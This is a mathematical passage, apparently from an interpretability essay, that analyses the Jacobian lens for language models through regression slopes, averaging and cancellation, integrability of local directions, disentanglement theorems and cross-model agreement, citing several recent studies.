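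This weakens the case for using the J-lens to tell which language a model computes in. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the readings of a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the model was computing in English. But on 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens produced mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese script. This split was less common with 300 texts per lens, but a researcher still can't infer the language of the computation from the language of the reading alone.

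### The mean Jacobian as a regression slope

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, propose that the mean Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the model's later activations. Let h be the activation at an earlier layer, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let f(h) be the average final-layer activation at the current and later positions. Linear regression looks for the matrix W and constant b that minimize the average squared length of f(h) − Wh − b. The best W is

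W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

This formula contains no derivatives. To connect it to the Jacobian, let p(h) be the probability density of the activations. If p falls to zero fast enough far from the centre, integration by parts gives

average of ∂fᵢ/∂hⱼ = −average of fᵢ(h) ∂log p(h)/∂hⱼ

For a Gaussian distribution, the gradient of log p(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this for every output i and input j gives

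average of J(h) = average of f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ = W*

By Stein's identity, when the activations are Gaussian, the mean Jacobian equals the regression slope, however curved f is. For example, suppose f(h) = h³, where h is a single Gaussian activation with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative is 3h², so the mean derivative is 3. The regression slope is the average of h⁴, which is also 3.

For other distributions there is a bias term. Let r(h) be the gradient of log p(h) plus Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which is zero everywhere only if the distribution is Gaussian. Then

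W* − average of J(h) = average of (f(h) − average of f) r(h)ᵀ

The bias can be large. Suppose h follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, again with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean derivative of h³ is still 3, but the regression slope is 6.

The regression account explains why the product disappears in the running example. When the inputs are independent and centred on zero, the best linear fit to x1 x2 is flat, so any single linear map, including the mean Jacobian, would lose the product. Yan and colleagues count this loss separately, as the error left by the best W and b, which here equals the product's entire variance.

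The account also treats the later output as a function of one activation, although the output depends on the activations at other positions too. The average Jacobian and the regression slope can therefore differ even when the activations are Gaussian. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from another position, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1, because differentiation holds c fixed. Regression on h alone gives a slope of 1.5, because h is correlated with c. Stein's identity would apply again if the regression included the activations at all positions, but the tuned lens and similar methods don't include them.

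Yan and colleagues estimated the error from curvature and the error from non-Gaussian activations at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both errors shrink as the starting layer gets closer to the end of the model, and so does the error they measured for the J-lens itself. They suggest that this explains why J-lens readings are poor in early layers. It may well be part of the explanation, but the trend is weak evidence for the regression account, because the remaining computation is closer to linear when fewer layers are left, and most accounts would therefore predict smaller errors.

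He et al. made a more direct comparison, using the same English texts to compute a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B and to fit a map by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The two gave different top tokens for 92% of the prompts at layer 21 and for 49% at layer 29. If the mean Jacobian were close to the regression slope, we would expect much more agreement. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian activations, because the penalty changes the slope and such maps usually predict the final activation at the same position, while the J-lens also includes later positions.

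### A few pairs of positions dominate

The J-lens weights every pair of source and target positions equally, but pairs with large Jacobians influence the average more. If a step has an effect of 1 for 99 pairs and 99 for the hundredth, the hundredth pair contributes half of the mean.

Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in short texts. The total was largest in early layers. In every layer, a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased with depth. Many of the largest Jacobians, particularly in later layers, linked a position to itself or to one nearby. Most of the other large ones involved a few positions that either affected many later positions or were affected by many earlier ones.

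The choice of positions is therefore an important part of the method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reference code leaves out the first 16 positions of each text because they receive a lot of attention and have unusual statistics.

Yan and colleagues suspected that the many pairs with small Jacobians mainly add noise, so they built J-lenses from only the largest Jacobians. They used 200 texts and tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known hidden concepts. The concept score in the table reflects how many combinations of layer and position had the hidden concept among the top ten tokens. The next-token score is the average number of layers, counting back from the last one, over which the top token stayed correct.

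| Position pairs in the average | Concept score | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the largest 10% or 20% raised the concept score by about 18%. Keeping 20% helped most on multilingual prompts, where the score rose from 40.07 to 48.40, but the score on multi-step questions fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. The researchers describe the work as unfinished and tested only one model, so the best cutoff may differ for other models.

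They also expected same-position pairs to carry next-token predictions and the other pairs to carry hidden concepts. But removing the same-position pairs lowered both the next-token score and the concept score, so the two abilities don't separate this way.

Selecting inputs by the size of the Jacobian can reduce noise, but it doesn't prevent cancellation. In the running example, the squared entries of the Jacobian add up to 4 at all four inputs, so a filter based on size can't distinguish between them, and the product still averages to zero.

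### Agreement across positions and contexts

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the regression account because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of them. For example, suppose one Jacobian has a gain of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and another has these gains reversed. Each has a clear top direction, but their mean has a gain of 2.5 along both axes and therefore no top direction.

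Researchers compared individual and mean Jacobians in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians on 96 texts, which included encyclopedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes. Each Jacobian described how small changes in a middle layer's activations at one position affect the last layer's activations at the next position. In two-dimensional plots of the 100 largest gains and the matching singular vectors, the mean Jacobian lay apart from the individual ones.

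This is a fair warning against interpreting the singular vectors of a mean Jacobian as typical of single inputs. But the comparison probably overstates the difference for the J-lens, which also includes effects at the same position. Same-position Jacobians all contain the identity matrix from the residual stream, and averaging doesn't cancel this shared part.

To describe what remains after averaging, Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of a direction v in the mean Jacobian into three factors. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, where the lag is the number of tokens between the change and its effect. Let G be the average of K over lags in one context. Then

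|mean Jacobian × v| = a × ρ_lag × ρ_context

- a is the average length of Kv, or how strongly the later layers respond to v.
- ρ_lag is the average length of Gv divided by a. It is 1 if the response is the same vector at every lag, and lower if responses at different lags partly cancel.
- ρ_context is the length of the mean response divided by the average length of Gv. It is 1 if Gv points the same way in every context, and 0 if the contexts cancel completely.

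The denominators cancel when we multiply the factors, so the formula holds for any network and any distribution of activations. It therefore can't be evidence for or against any claim about how language models work.

The running example has no token positions, so we can treat it as having a single lag, with ρ_lag = 1. A step along (1, 0) changes the output by (x2, 1). This change always has length 1.414, but its average is (0, 1), which has length 1. The product of the factors is therefore 1.414 × 1 × 0.707 = 1. The table also includes the direction in which both inputs rise together and the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

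| Direction | Average response a | ρ_context | Strength in mean Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1.707 | 0.828 | 1.414 |
| (0.707, −0.707) | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |

A step along the last direction changes the product at the two inputs where x1 and x2 have opposite signs. It raises the product at one and lowers it by the same amount at the other, so the direction's strength in the mean Jacobian is zero.

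Averaging also limits which words the J-lens can detect, because the lens computes each token's vector from the mean Jacobian. If a token's row of the unembedding matrix has a nonzero weight only on the product, the token's J-lens vector in the example is (0, 0), so the lens can't detect that token in any activation.

Ostrow and colleagues also give a condition under which averaging recovers directions that all contexts share. They assume that each Jacobian is the sum of a shared part and a context-specific part whose typical size is no greater. If the context-specific responses in different contexts overlap little, they mostly cancel in the average. With an overlap of 1%, what remains of them is at most a tenth of the strongest shared gain. The researchers did not measure this overlap in language models, so how closely real models meet the condition is unknown.

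### Tests with a hidden Markov model

Ostrow and colleagues tested whether the three factors predict what the lens finds by training small transformers on a process they could control, a hidden Markov model. Its hidden states change at random, and the tokens it emits depend on them. Three independent hidden states each moved around a ring of positions. About one token in five revealed all three positions and the rest were blank, so the transformers had to remember each position and work out where it would move next. The researchers could calculate the three factors exactly for the Bayes filter, the best possible predictor for this process.

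First, they varied how often a state jumped to a random position, which determines how long old information stays useful. The predicted values of a were 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50. The lens always ranked the states in this order with two-layer transformers trained from eight random starts.

Next, they varied how far each state moved per token. One state stayed still, one made a quarter turn and one made a half turn. Movement makes the responses at successive lags point in different directions, so the predicted values of ρ_lag were 1, 0.35 and 0.24. The lens ranked the states correctly in every transformer at the first layer they examined, and in all but one at the second.

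The third test closely resembles the running example. Each state took one of two values, and a visible key of +1 or −1 determined whether the next token showed the true value or its opposite. The model had to multiply the shown value by the key to recover the true value. For the Bayes filter, ρ_context equals the average of the key, just as the product's response to x1 in the mean Jacobian equals the average of x2.

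The transformers again ranked the states in the predicted order, but the result was noisier. For the state whose key averaged zero, ρ_context was much higher in the transformers than in the Bayes filter. Ostrow and colleagues speculate that transformers are biased toward representing information in a form that doesn't depend on context. If so, averaging would lose less in trained networks than the example suggests.

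The theory also predicted the settings at which two states should swap places in the ranking. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter. In the transformers, the swap happened at a probability of not jumping that was within 0.07 of the predicted value. These are good tests because the researchers derived the rankings in advance, but the models were tiny and the task was easy. Nobody has yet shown that the three factors predict which concepts a J-lens finds in a large language model.

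### Strength and variance

The J-space explains only a small share of the variance in activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's strength in the mean Jacobian sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the variance along it.

The proof uses a map with two perpendicular directions. The later layers respond equally strongly to both in every context. The response to the first is always the same, while the response to the second changes sign between contexts and from one token to the next, so only the first appears in the mean Jacobian. The variance of the activations along each direction can be chosen without affecting the Jacobians. If the variances are 0.01 and 1, the first direction explains about 1% of the total variance, and if they are 99 and 1, it explains 99%.

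The theory is therefore consistent with either a small or a large J-space. We cannot conclude from the small share that J-lens directions are unimportant, or that the method has picked out a special part of the activation.

### Effects that reverse

Defining features by a mean Jacobian selects directions that the model uses in roughly the same way wherever they occur. This suits a concept such as "spider", which tends to make the same words more likely across many contexts, but it works much less well for an operation that depends on context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which requires the model to process every later statement differently.

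Comparing the mean Jacobian with M shows how much a direction loses. For a direction v of length one,

vᵀMv = |mean Jacobian × v|² + average of |(J(x) − mean Jacobian) v|²

The left side is the average squared response, the first term on the right is the part that averaging keeps, and the second is the part that it loses. For (0.707, 0.707) in the example, the equation is 3 = 2 + 1. For (0.707, −0.707), it is 1 = 0 + 1, so averaging loses the entire response. In a transformer, both matrices have to use the same source positions and lags, or the comparison is meaningless.

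A direction with a large lost part may belong to a context-dependent operation, or the later layers may respond to it erratically. The formula can't distinguish these cases. To recover an operation, we need to know what its effect depends on.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for effects that depend on the lag. Each lens multiplies the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. This gives the usual average when ω is 0, but when ω is π the weights alternate between −1 and +1, so a response that changes sign at every token adds up instead of cancelling. In the hidden Markov model, each lens gave the most weight to the state that moved at the matching speed, though these results come from a single random start. The researchers suggest that these lenses could find fast-changing information such as syntax, but they haven't tested this in a language model.

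One option for effects that depend on context is to average over groups of similar activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, a variant of the J-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and computes a mean Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight matrices into one, with positive or negative weights chosen so that the lens finds the hidden steps in a set of training questions. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded weight changes to search for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model, and the J++-lens ranked the relevant word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. The clusters may not be the reason, because the J++-lens also computes its Jacobians with a modified backward pass that reduces noise.

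Combining the clusters into one matrix still requires a compromise. Suppose we group the inputs of the running example by the sign of x2. The mean Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) when x2 is +1, and rows (−1, 0) and (1, 1) when x2 is −1. Weighting both matrices by 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, in which the product's row is (0, 0). Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which restore the product's response to x1 but remove the sum. The restored response also has the wrong sign whenever x2 is −1. Keeping the two matrices separate avoids both errors, but the direction that raises the product then depends on which cluster the input belongs to.

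## When directions found at single inputs form one global set

Averaging Jacobians always produces one set of directions, even when the directions at different inputs are completely different. Whether that set describes the map depends on what the Jacobians at different inputs have in common. They may be identical, have the same singular vectors, or share only a subspace. In the weakest case, they have nothing in common but still change smoothly from one input to the next.

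### Identical Jacobians and fixed singular vectors

Suppose J(x) is the same matrix J throughout a connected domain, meaning one in which a path joins any two points. Then f is affine:

f(x) = J x + b

The proof subtracts Jx from f(x). The difference has a Jacobian of zero, so it doesn't change along any path in the domain and must be a constant, b. If the domain has two separate pieces, b can differ between them. If a whole network met this condition, its non-linear layers would be unnecessary, though a single layer may come close to meeting it.

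A weaker condition allows the gains to vary but keeps the singular vectors fixed:

J(x) = U diag(s(x)) Vᵀ

Here U and V are the same orthogonal matrices at every x in a convex domain, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The entries of s can be negative, so that an output direction doesn't have to flip when an effect changes sign. Now measure the input along the columns of V, as y = Vᵀx, and the output along the columns of U, as z = Uᵀf(x). In these coordinates the Jacobian is diagonal, so zᵢ doesn't respond to yⱼ unless i = j. Take two inputs with the same yᵢ. On the line between them yᵢ stays constant, so zᵢ does too. Each output coordinate therefore depends on only one input coordinate, and the map is a set of separate one-dimensional functions:

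f(x) = h1(v1·x) u1 + h2(v2·x) u2 + …

In this case the singular vectors found at one input are valid everywhere. The domain has to be convex because two inputs in different arms of a C-shaped domain, for example, can have the same yᵢ but different zᵢ.

The running example f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2) fails this condition, since its top input direction turns by 26.6 degrees between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Replacing the sum with half the sum of squares gives the map (x1 x2, (x1² + x2²)/2), whose Jacobian has rows (x2, x1) and (x1, x2). The input directions are then (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) at every input, with gains x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Whether the product has fixed directions therefore depends on which other outputs we analyse with it.

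Two symmetric matrices have a common set of perpendicular eigenvectors exactly when multiplying them in either order gives the same result, so two inputs can be checked quickly by multiplying their JᵀJ matrices in both orders. In the original example, JᵀJ has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5) at (2, 1), and rows (5, 3) and (3, 2) at (1, 2). One product has rows (19, 12) and (30, 19), and the other has rows (19, 30) and (12, 19). The products differ, so no single set of input directions works for both inputs.

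### A shared subspace

Many maps depend on their input only through a few projections. Suppose that f(x) = g(Ax), where A has k rows and x has more than k coordinates. By the chain rule,

J_f(x) = J_g(Ax) A

Every row of J_f(x) is a weighted sum of the rows of A, so every input direction with non-zero gain lies in the subspace that those rows span. Within this subspace, the directions can change from one input to another. If we add a third input variable that the function ignores to the running example, the directions still differ between inputs, but they all lie in the plane of x1 and x2.

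The converse is also true on a convex domain. If the rows of every Jacobian lie in one subspace, then f depends only on the input's projection onto that subspace. This is because two inputs with the same projection differ by a vector perpendicular to the subspace, and moving along the line between them doesn't change f.

Statisticians studied this case long before neural network researchers did. With a single projection, f(x) = g(a·x), the gradient is g′(a·x) a, which lies along a at every input. Average-derivative methods estimate a by averaging gradients. Like the mean Jacobian, they fail if the gradients cancel. The gradient second-moment matrix M avoids this problem. Engineers who simulate physical systems call the span of M's leading eigenvectors an active subspace.

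The shared subspace doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and we keep only the projections onto the k leading eigenvectors of M. Let g be the best prediction of f from those projections. Then

average of |f(x) − g|² ≤ λ_(k+1) + … + λ_n

where the λs on the right are the eigenvalues for the directions we dropped. The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, by which the variance of a function of standard Gaussians is at most its average squared gradient. We apply it to the dropped directions with the kept ones fixed.

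For the running example, M has eigenvalues 3 and 1. If we keep only the direction (1, 1), the bound on the error is 1. The actual error is 0.5, because the sum x1 + x2 also predicts part of the product. The total variance of the two outputs is 3, so this direction accounts for five-sixths of it. For other distributions, the bound includes an extra constant, which can be very large when the data form well-separated clusters, because the gradients inside each cluster then give little information about how f differs between clusters.

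A shared subspace narrows the search for features but doesn't identify them individually, because any set of axes in the subspace fits the condition equally well.

### Directions that turn from input to input

Directions that change from point to point can still form a consistent system. North and east point in different directions in space at different places on the globe, but lines of latitude and longitude form a grid. Similarly, a researcher can trace a curve by following one singular vector from input to input, as Ramesh and colleagues did in image generators. But with two or more directions, the curves don't always form a surface.

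The standard example is in three dimensions. At every input (x1, x2, x3), let

X = (1, 0, 0) and Y = (0, 1, x1)

X and Y both vary smoothly. Suppose a path starts at the origin and goes a distance h along X, h along Y, back h along X, and back h along Y. The positions after each step are (h, 0, 0), (h, h, h²), (0, h, h²) and (0, 0, h²). If X and Y followed the grid lines of a common surface, the path would return to the origin. Instead, it ends h² away in the third coordinate, a direction in which neither X nor Y pointed at the origin. With h = 0.1, the gap is 0.01.

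The Lie bracket measures this gap. It is the rate at which Y changes along X minus the rate at which X changes along Y. In the example, Y changes by (0, 0, 1) per unit of x1 and X is constant, so the bracket is (0, 0, 1).

We can also prove directly that no surface is tangent to both directions. Near the origin, such a surface would have the form x3 = q(x1, x2). Tangency to X would require its slope in x1 to be 0, and tangency to Y would require its slope in x2 to be x1. Differentiating the first slope with respect to x2 gives 0, and differentiating the second with respect to x1 gives 1. But both results are the same mixed second derivative of q, so they would have to be equal, which is a contradiction.

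Frobenius's theorem covers the general case. Suppose each input has a subspace of directions, and the subspaces all have the same dimension and vary smoothly with the input. The subspaces are tangent to a family of surfaces exactly when the Lie bracket of any two vector fields in the subspaces also lies in the subspaces. The subspaces are then called integrable, and the surfaces are called leaves.

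Even a simple map can fail this test. The Jacobian of (x1, x2 + x1 x3) has rows (1, 0, 0) and (x3, 1, x1). Subtracting x3 times the first row from the second gives (0, 1, x1), so X and Y span the Jacobian's row space at every input. The loop above returns the output to (0, 0) but moves the input from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, h²). Steps along row-space directions can therefore add up to a change in the input that leaves the output the same, so those steps don't give consistent coordinates for the input.

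The unread directions don't have this problem. At each input of this map, the unread direction is (0, −x1, 1), and following it traces a curve of inputs with the same output. More generally, wherever the Jacobian has constant rank, the unread directions (those with zero gain) are tangent to the sets of inputs with equal outputs.

### Tests on trained classifiers

Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, proved that for a ReLU classifier, the subspaces of input directions that change the prediction to first order are integrable wherever their dimension is constant. They obtained these subspaces from the matrix JᵀFJ, where F is the Fisher matrix of the predicted probabilities. With C classes, this matrix has rank at most C − 1 because the probabilities sum to one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at most nine of 784 independent directions can change a ten-class network's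 prediction to first order.

The theorem is less informative than it sounds. Inside a linear region, the logits are Ax + b, with the same A at every input. The softmax function depends only on differences between logits, so the differences between the rows of A span the subspace at every input in the region. The surfaces there are just flat, parallel pieces. The linear regions of MNIST classifiers are tiny, so the important question is whether the pieces in neighbouring regions join up.

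*Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (Tron and Fioresi, 2024) calculated the brackets for networks trained on MNIST with three activation functions. GELU and the sigmoid are smooth, so in those networks the subspaces turn continuously. The table shows averages over 100 random points.

| Activation function | Dimension of the subspace | Dimension after adding the brackets |
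|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GELU | 9 | 44.84 |
| Sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

Nine vector fields form 36 pairs, so the fields and their brackets can span at most 45 dimensions. In the sigmoid network, every bracket pointed in a new direction, and the GELU network came close to that. This makes it less likely that local directions in language models fit onto common surfaces, because most of those models also use smooth activation functions.

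But the test counts any non-zero bracket, however small, so it doesn't measure how far one can move before the failure matters. The test points were also images of random pixel values rather than digits. In the ReLU network, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of JᵀFJ was typically orders of magnitude lower for digits than for random images, so for real digits it may be hard to say which nine directions belong to the subspace.

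The ReLU network passed because its subspaces are constant inside each region, but they can jump at the boundaries between regions. For the function ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), which returns the larger of two positive numbers, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) where the inputs are equal. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) proves that for almost all choices of weights, no smooth vector fields can span a ReLU classifier's subspaces across the boundaries. The proof does not cover the case where the subspace is the same everywhere.

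Novelli and colleagues restore integrability by replacing the subspace with zero at the boundaries. They use vector fields that shrink to zero near a boundary, so a path that follows them never reaches it. They describe the change as immaterial for machine learning because the affected inputs have zero volume. However, it has a large effect on the surfaces, because none of them can then cross a boundary. In the ordinary MNIST network that Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured, all 10,000 test images were in different linear regions. If the boundaries here divide the images in the same way, each image has its own surface.

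This makes it hard to accept Grementieri and Fioresi's conclusion that all valid digits lie on one surface, which they call the data leaf. In their experiments, they started at one test image and took steps of length 0.1 toward another, projecting each step onto the nine-dimensional subspace. In the examples they show, the path reached the second image within 5,000 steps. When they started from a noisy image, the path still hadn't reached a clean digit after 10,000 steps, and the noise remained. They ran these tests on a partly trained network because the gradients become very small by the end of training.

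Such paths can cross many linear regions, and the subspace can turn at each boundary. In the three-dimensional example, paths along X and Y can connect any two points because X and Y aren't integrable. A path between two digits is therefore poor evidence that they share a surface. The algorithm's failure to find paths from noisy images is somewhat better evidence of separation, but it always moves as directly toward the target as the subspace allows, so it could get stuck even when a longer route exists.

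### Recovering global factors from local geometry

Research on disentanglement studies a related problem for generators. A few underlying factors z, such as an object's position and colour, determine an image g(z), and the goal is to recover the factors from the images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, take two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance, and rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The new coordinates have the same distribution but mix the factors. A generator that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces exactly the same images from the new coordinates, so we can't tell which coordinates are the original factors, however much data we have.

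Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, add the assumption of local isometry:

J(z)ᵀ J(z) = I

If the map from the factors z to images is locally isometric, every small step in z changes the image by the length of that step. All the gains equal 1, so the singular vectors at any one input are arbitrary, but the condition still almost determines the factors. Suppose two sets of coordinates for the same images are both locally isometric, and let q convert one into the other. The Jacobian of q is orthogonal everywhere, so q preserves the length of every path. It therefore maps straight lines to straight lines, which makes it a single rotation or reflection plus a shift. This leaves one unknown rotation for the whole dataset instead of one at every input. Independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions,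 can find it if the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian. The theorem still holds if each factor is rescaled by its own non-linear function.

Horan and colleagues estimate the local directions from each image's nearest neighbours, align them across the dataset, and apply independent component analysis. They tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images generated by StyleGAN2, each varying two known factors, such as the pose and fur colour of a cat. The method recovered the factors in all eight sets, but standard autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis. On one set of cat images, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

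Local isometry held only roughly for those cat images. Distances between neighbouring images had a correlation of 0.68 with distances between their recovered coordinates, so the method tolerates some violation of its assumption. However, the researchers took the factors from directions in StyleGAN2's latent space that were already known to be interpretable, and sampled the factors independently and evenly. Ordinary photographs vary in many more ways, and those variations are often correlated.

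Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient when the latent coordinates are independent. A model is disentangled in his sense if the density of the generated images is a product of independent terms, one for each latent coordinate. This happens exactly when two conditions hold at almost every z:

- The input directions of J(z) are the coordinate axes.
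- The gain of each coordinate depends only on that coordinate.

The second condition comes from the formula for the density of the generated images,

p(g(z)) = p1(z1)/s1(z) × p2(z2)/s2(z) × …

If s1 depended on z2, the first term would too, and the terms would not be independent. The output directions can still turn freely. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder gives the map (cos z1, sin z1, z2). Its input directions are always the axes and its gains are always 1, but the output direction for z1 turns as we move around the cylinder. A global set of input directions therefore doesn't require a global set of output directions. Allen's conditions are closely related to local isometry, because rescaling each coordinate to make its gain 1 reduces them to JᵀJ = I.

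Polar coordinates meet only the first condition. The map from (r, θ) to (r cos θ, r sin θ) has the Jacobian columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ). These columns are perpendicular, so the input directions are the r and θ axes, but the gain along θ is r, which changes with the input.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require only perpendicular columns, which does not single out one description of the data. In their example, the position of a ball on a field can be described by x and y or by distance and angle, and the columns are perpendicular either way. To choose between the two, Simon and colleagues assume either that the factors are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, or that every combination of factor values can occur. On a rectangular field, the second assumption favours x and y, because the greatest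 possible distance depends on the angle. On a field shaped like half a ring, it would favour distance and angle. The local geometry is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the shape of the data's domain.

Their proof also needs a more technical assumption. When two candidate generators produce the same images, the angle between their output directions can vary with the factors. Simon and colleagues assume that any such variation appears when factors change one at a time. They argue that variation that appears only when several factors change together would belong to no single factor. This is a reasonable way to define a factor, but the assumption would be hard to check because it concerns every pair of candidate generators rather than one trained network. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats perpendicular columns as one case in a broader class of constraints on the generator.

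These theorems help explain why variational autoencoders (VAEs) often separate factors without labels. A VAE's encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over the latent coordinates, and its decoder turns latent vectors back into images. To save computation, designers usually make the covariance matrix Σ of that Gaussian diagonal. Allen shows that the best Σ satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (average of JᵀJ − R) / (βσ²)

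Here J is the decoder's Jacobian, R involves the decoder's second derivatives and the reconstruction error, σ² is the variance of the image noise, and β is a weight in the training objective. A diagonal Σ encourages the right-hand side to be diagonal, which would align the input directions with the axes. But the formula constrains only the average difference between JᵀJ and R, so this alignment is only a tendency.

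*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) similarly describes the right singular vectors of the decoder's Jacobian in a well disentangled VAE as the coordinate axes, up to order and sign. The paper says that the factors separate by how much they change the reconstruction. For example, moving a shape alters more pixels than resizing it. Factors that change the image equally should therefore be hard to separate, because singular vectors with equal singular values can be rotated among themselves and still be singular vectors.

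Nobody trains the residual stream of a language model to have such axes, but the theorems suggest two measurements. A researcher could look for a single rotation of the stream that makes JᵀJ nearly diagonal at many inputs, then check whether each gain varies only with its own coordinate.

### Measuring agreement between inputs

Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so we need to measure how close they come. One option is to compare the subspaces spanned by the top k input directions at two inputs. If the columns of V1 and V2 are those directions, the singular values of V1ᵀV2 are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. For two random subspaces in n dimensions, the average squared cosine is k/n, or 0.01 for 50 directions in 5,000 dimensions. The measured average should be clearly higher than this before we claim that the subspaces agree.

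Choi and colleagues used such subspaces in a 2023 paper to find global directions in image generators. They computed local directions at many points of a generator's latent space and looked for the subspace closest to all the local subspaces, measuring distance by the angles between them. They then chose axes inside it by similar averaging, and reported that these axes separated image attributes better than earlier global directions did. Averaging subspaces avoids one problem of the mean Jacobian, because v and −v span the same line and can't cancel.

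Averaging directions doesn't guarantee a meaningful result. In the running example, the top input directions at (2, 1) and (1, 2) average to (0.707, 0.707), which is 13.3 degrees from each. If we measure output changes with the Fisher metric, the top directions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) are equally good averages, and both are 45 degrees from either original. The typical distance from the average is therefore as important as the average.

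Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, study models that predict brain-scan responses from a neural network's activations. A linear model would have the same Jacobian for every stimulus, so they measure non-linearity by how much the Jacobian varies across stimuli. The variation grew from the primary visual cortex to higher visual areas, consistent with the accepted view of how the visual system is organized. Because this measures the fitted model, it reflects the brain only as far as that model does.

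Spread of this kind tests only the strongest condition, that all the Jacobians are identical. The map h(x) = x³ has the same input direction everywhere, yet its Jacobian grows from 0 to 12 as x goes from 0 to 2. Testing whether directions agree requires separating changes in direction from changes in gain. Ostrow and colleagues' context coherence comes closer to doing this for a single direction in a language model, because it compares the responses to that direction across contexts.

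### Agreement between models

A set of directions might also count as global if independently trained models share it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests this for the J-lens, which gives every word a direction based on the mean Jacobian. For each of 23 language models from five families, it tabulates the cosine between every pair of directions for 1,456 common words. It then compares the tables between models with a score that averages 0 for unrelated tables and is 1 for proportional ones. For models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

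Much of this agreement comes from the unembedding matrices, which alone scored 0.64. With trained unembedding matrices but randomly reset layers, the score was 0.57. The learned layers therefore add a moderate amount of agreement.

The researchers also tried to transfer directions from one model to another. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, applied it to the vectors of 300 other words, and added the results to the second model's activations. In late layers, the effects on about 2,500 other words correlated at 0.72 with the effects of the second model's own vectors. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78. A linear map fitted only to the unembedding vectors reached 0.68, so using Jacobians helped only slightly at that depth. It helped more in early layers.

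The rotation also worked, though less well, between language models and image classifiers that had not been trained on text. A rotated vector raised the score of the right class or word by only 20% to 23% as much as the receiving model's own vector did.

Comparing angles makes sense here because each part of a transformer normalizes the residual stream before using it. Suppose we apply an invertible matrix to the stream. With the most common kind of normalization, the next linear layer can undo this for every activation only if the matrix is a rotation or reflection, apart from an overall scale. This makes Euclidean length in the residual stream less arbitrary.

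Agreement between models doesn't imply agreement between inputs, because the experiment averages each model's Jacobians over inputs before comparing the models. Two networks that compute the running example on inputs of +1 and −1 would agree perfectly, even though both averages leave out the product. The experiment shows that the averaged directions are reproducible, but each model may still use many other directions that change with context.

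### Several local descriptions

If no single set of directions fits all inputs, we can use a different set for each group of inputs. In a 2022 paper on what they call the polytope lens, Black and colleagues treat a network's linear regions as the basic units of description. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A network has far too many regions to study one at a time, so they propose grouping those with similar affine maps. On this view, a direction has a definite meaning only within a group.

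This works well for the function that returns the larger of two positive numbers. It can be described exactly with only two groups and a simple rule for choosing between them.

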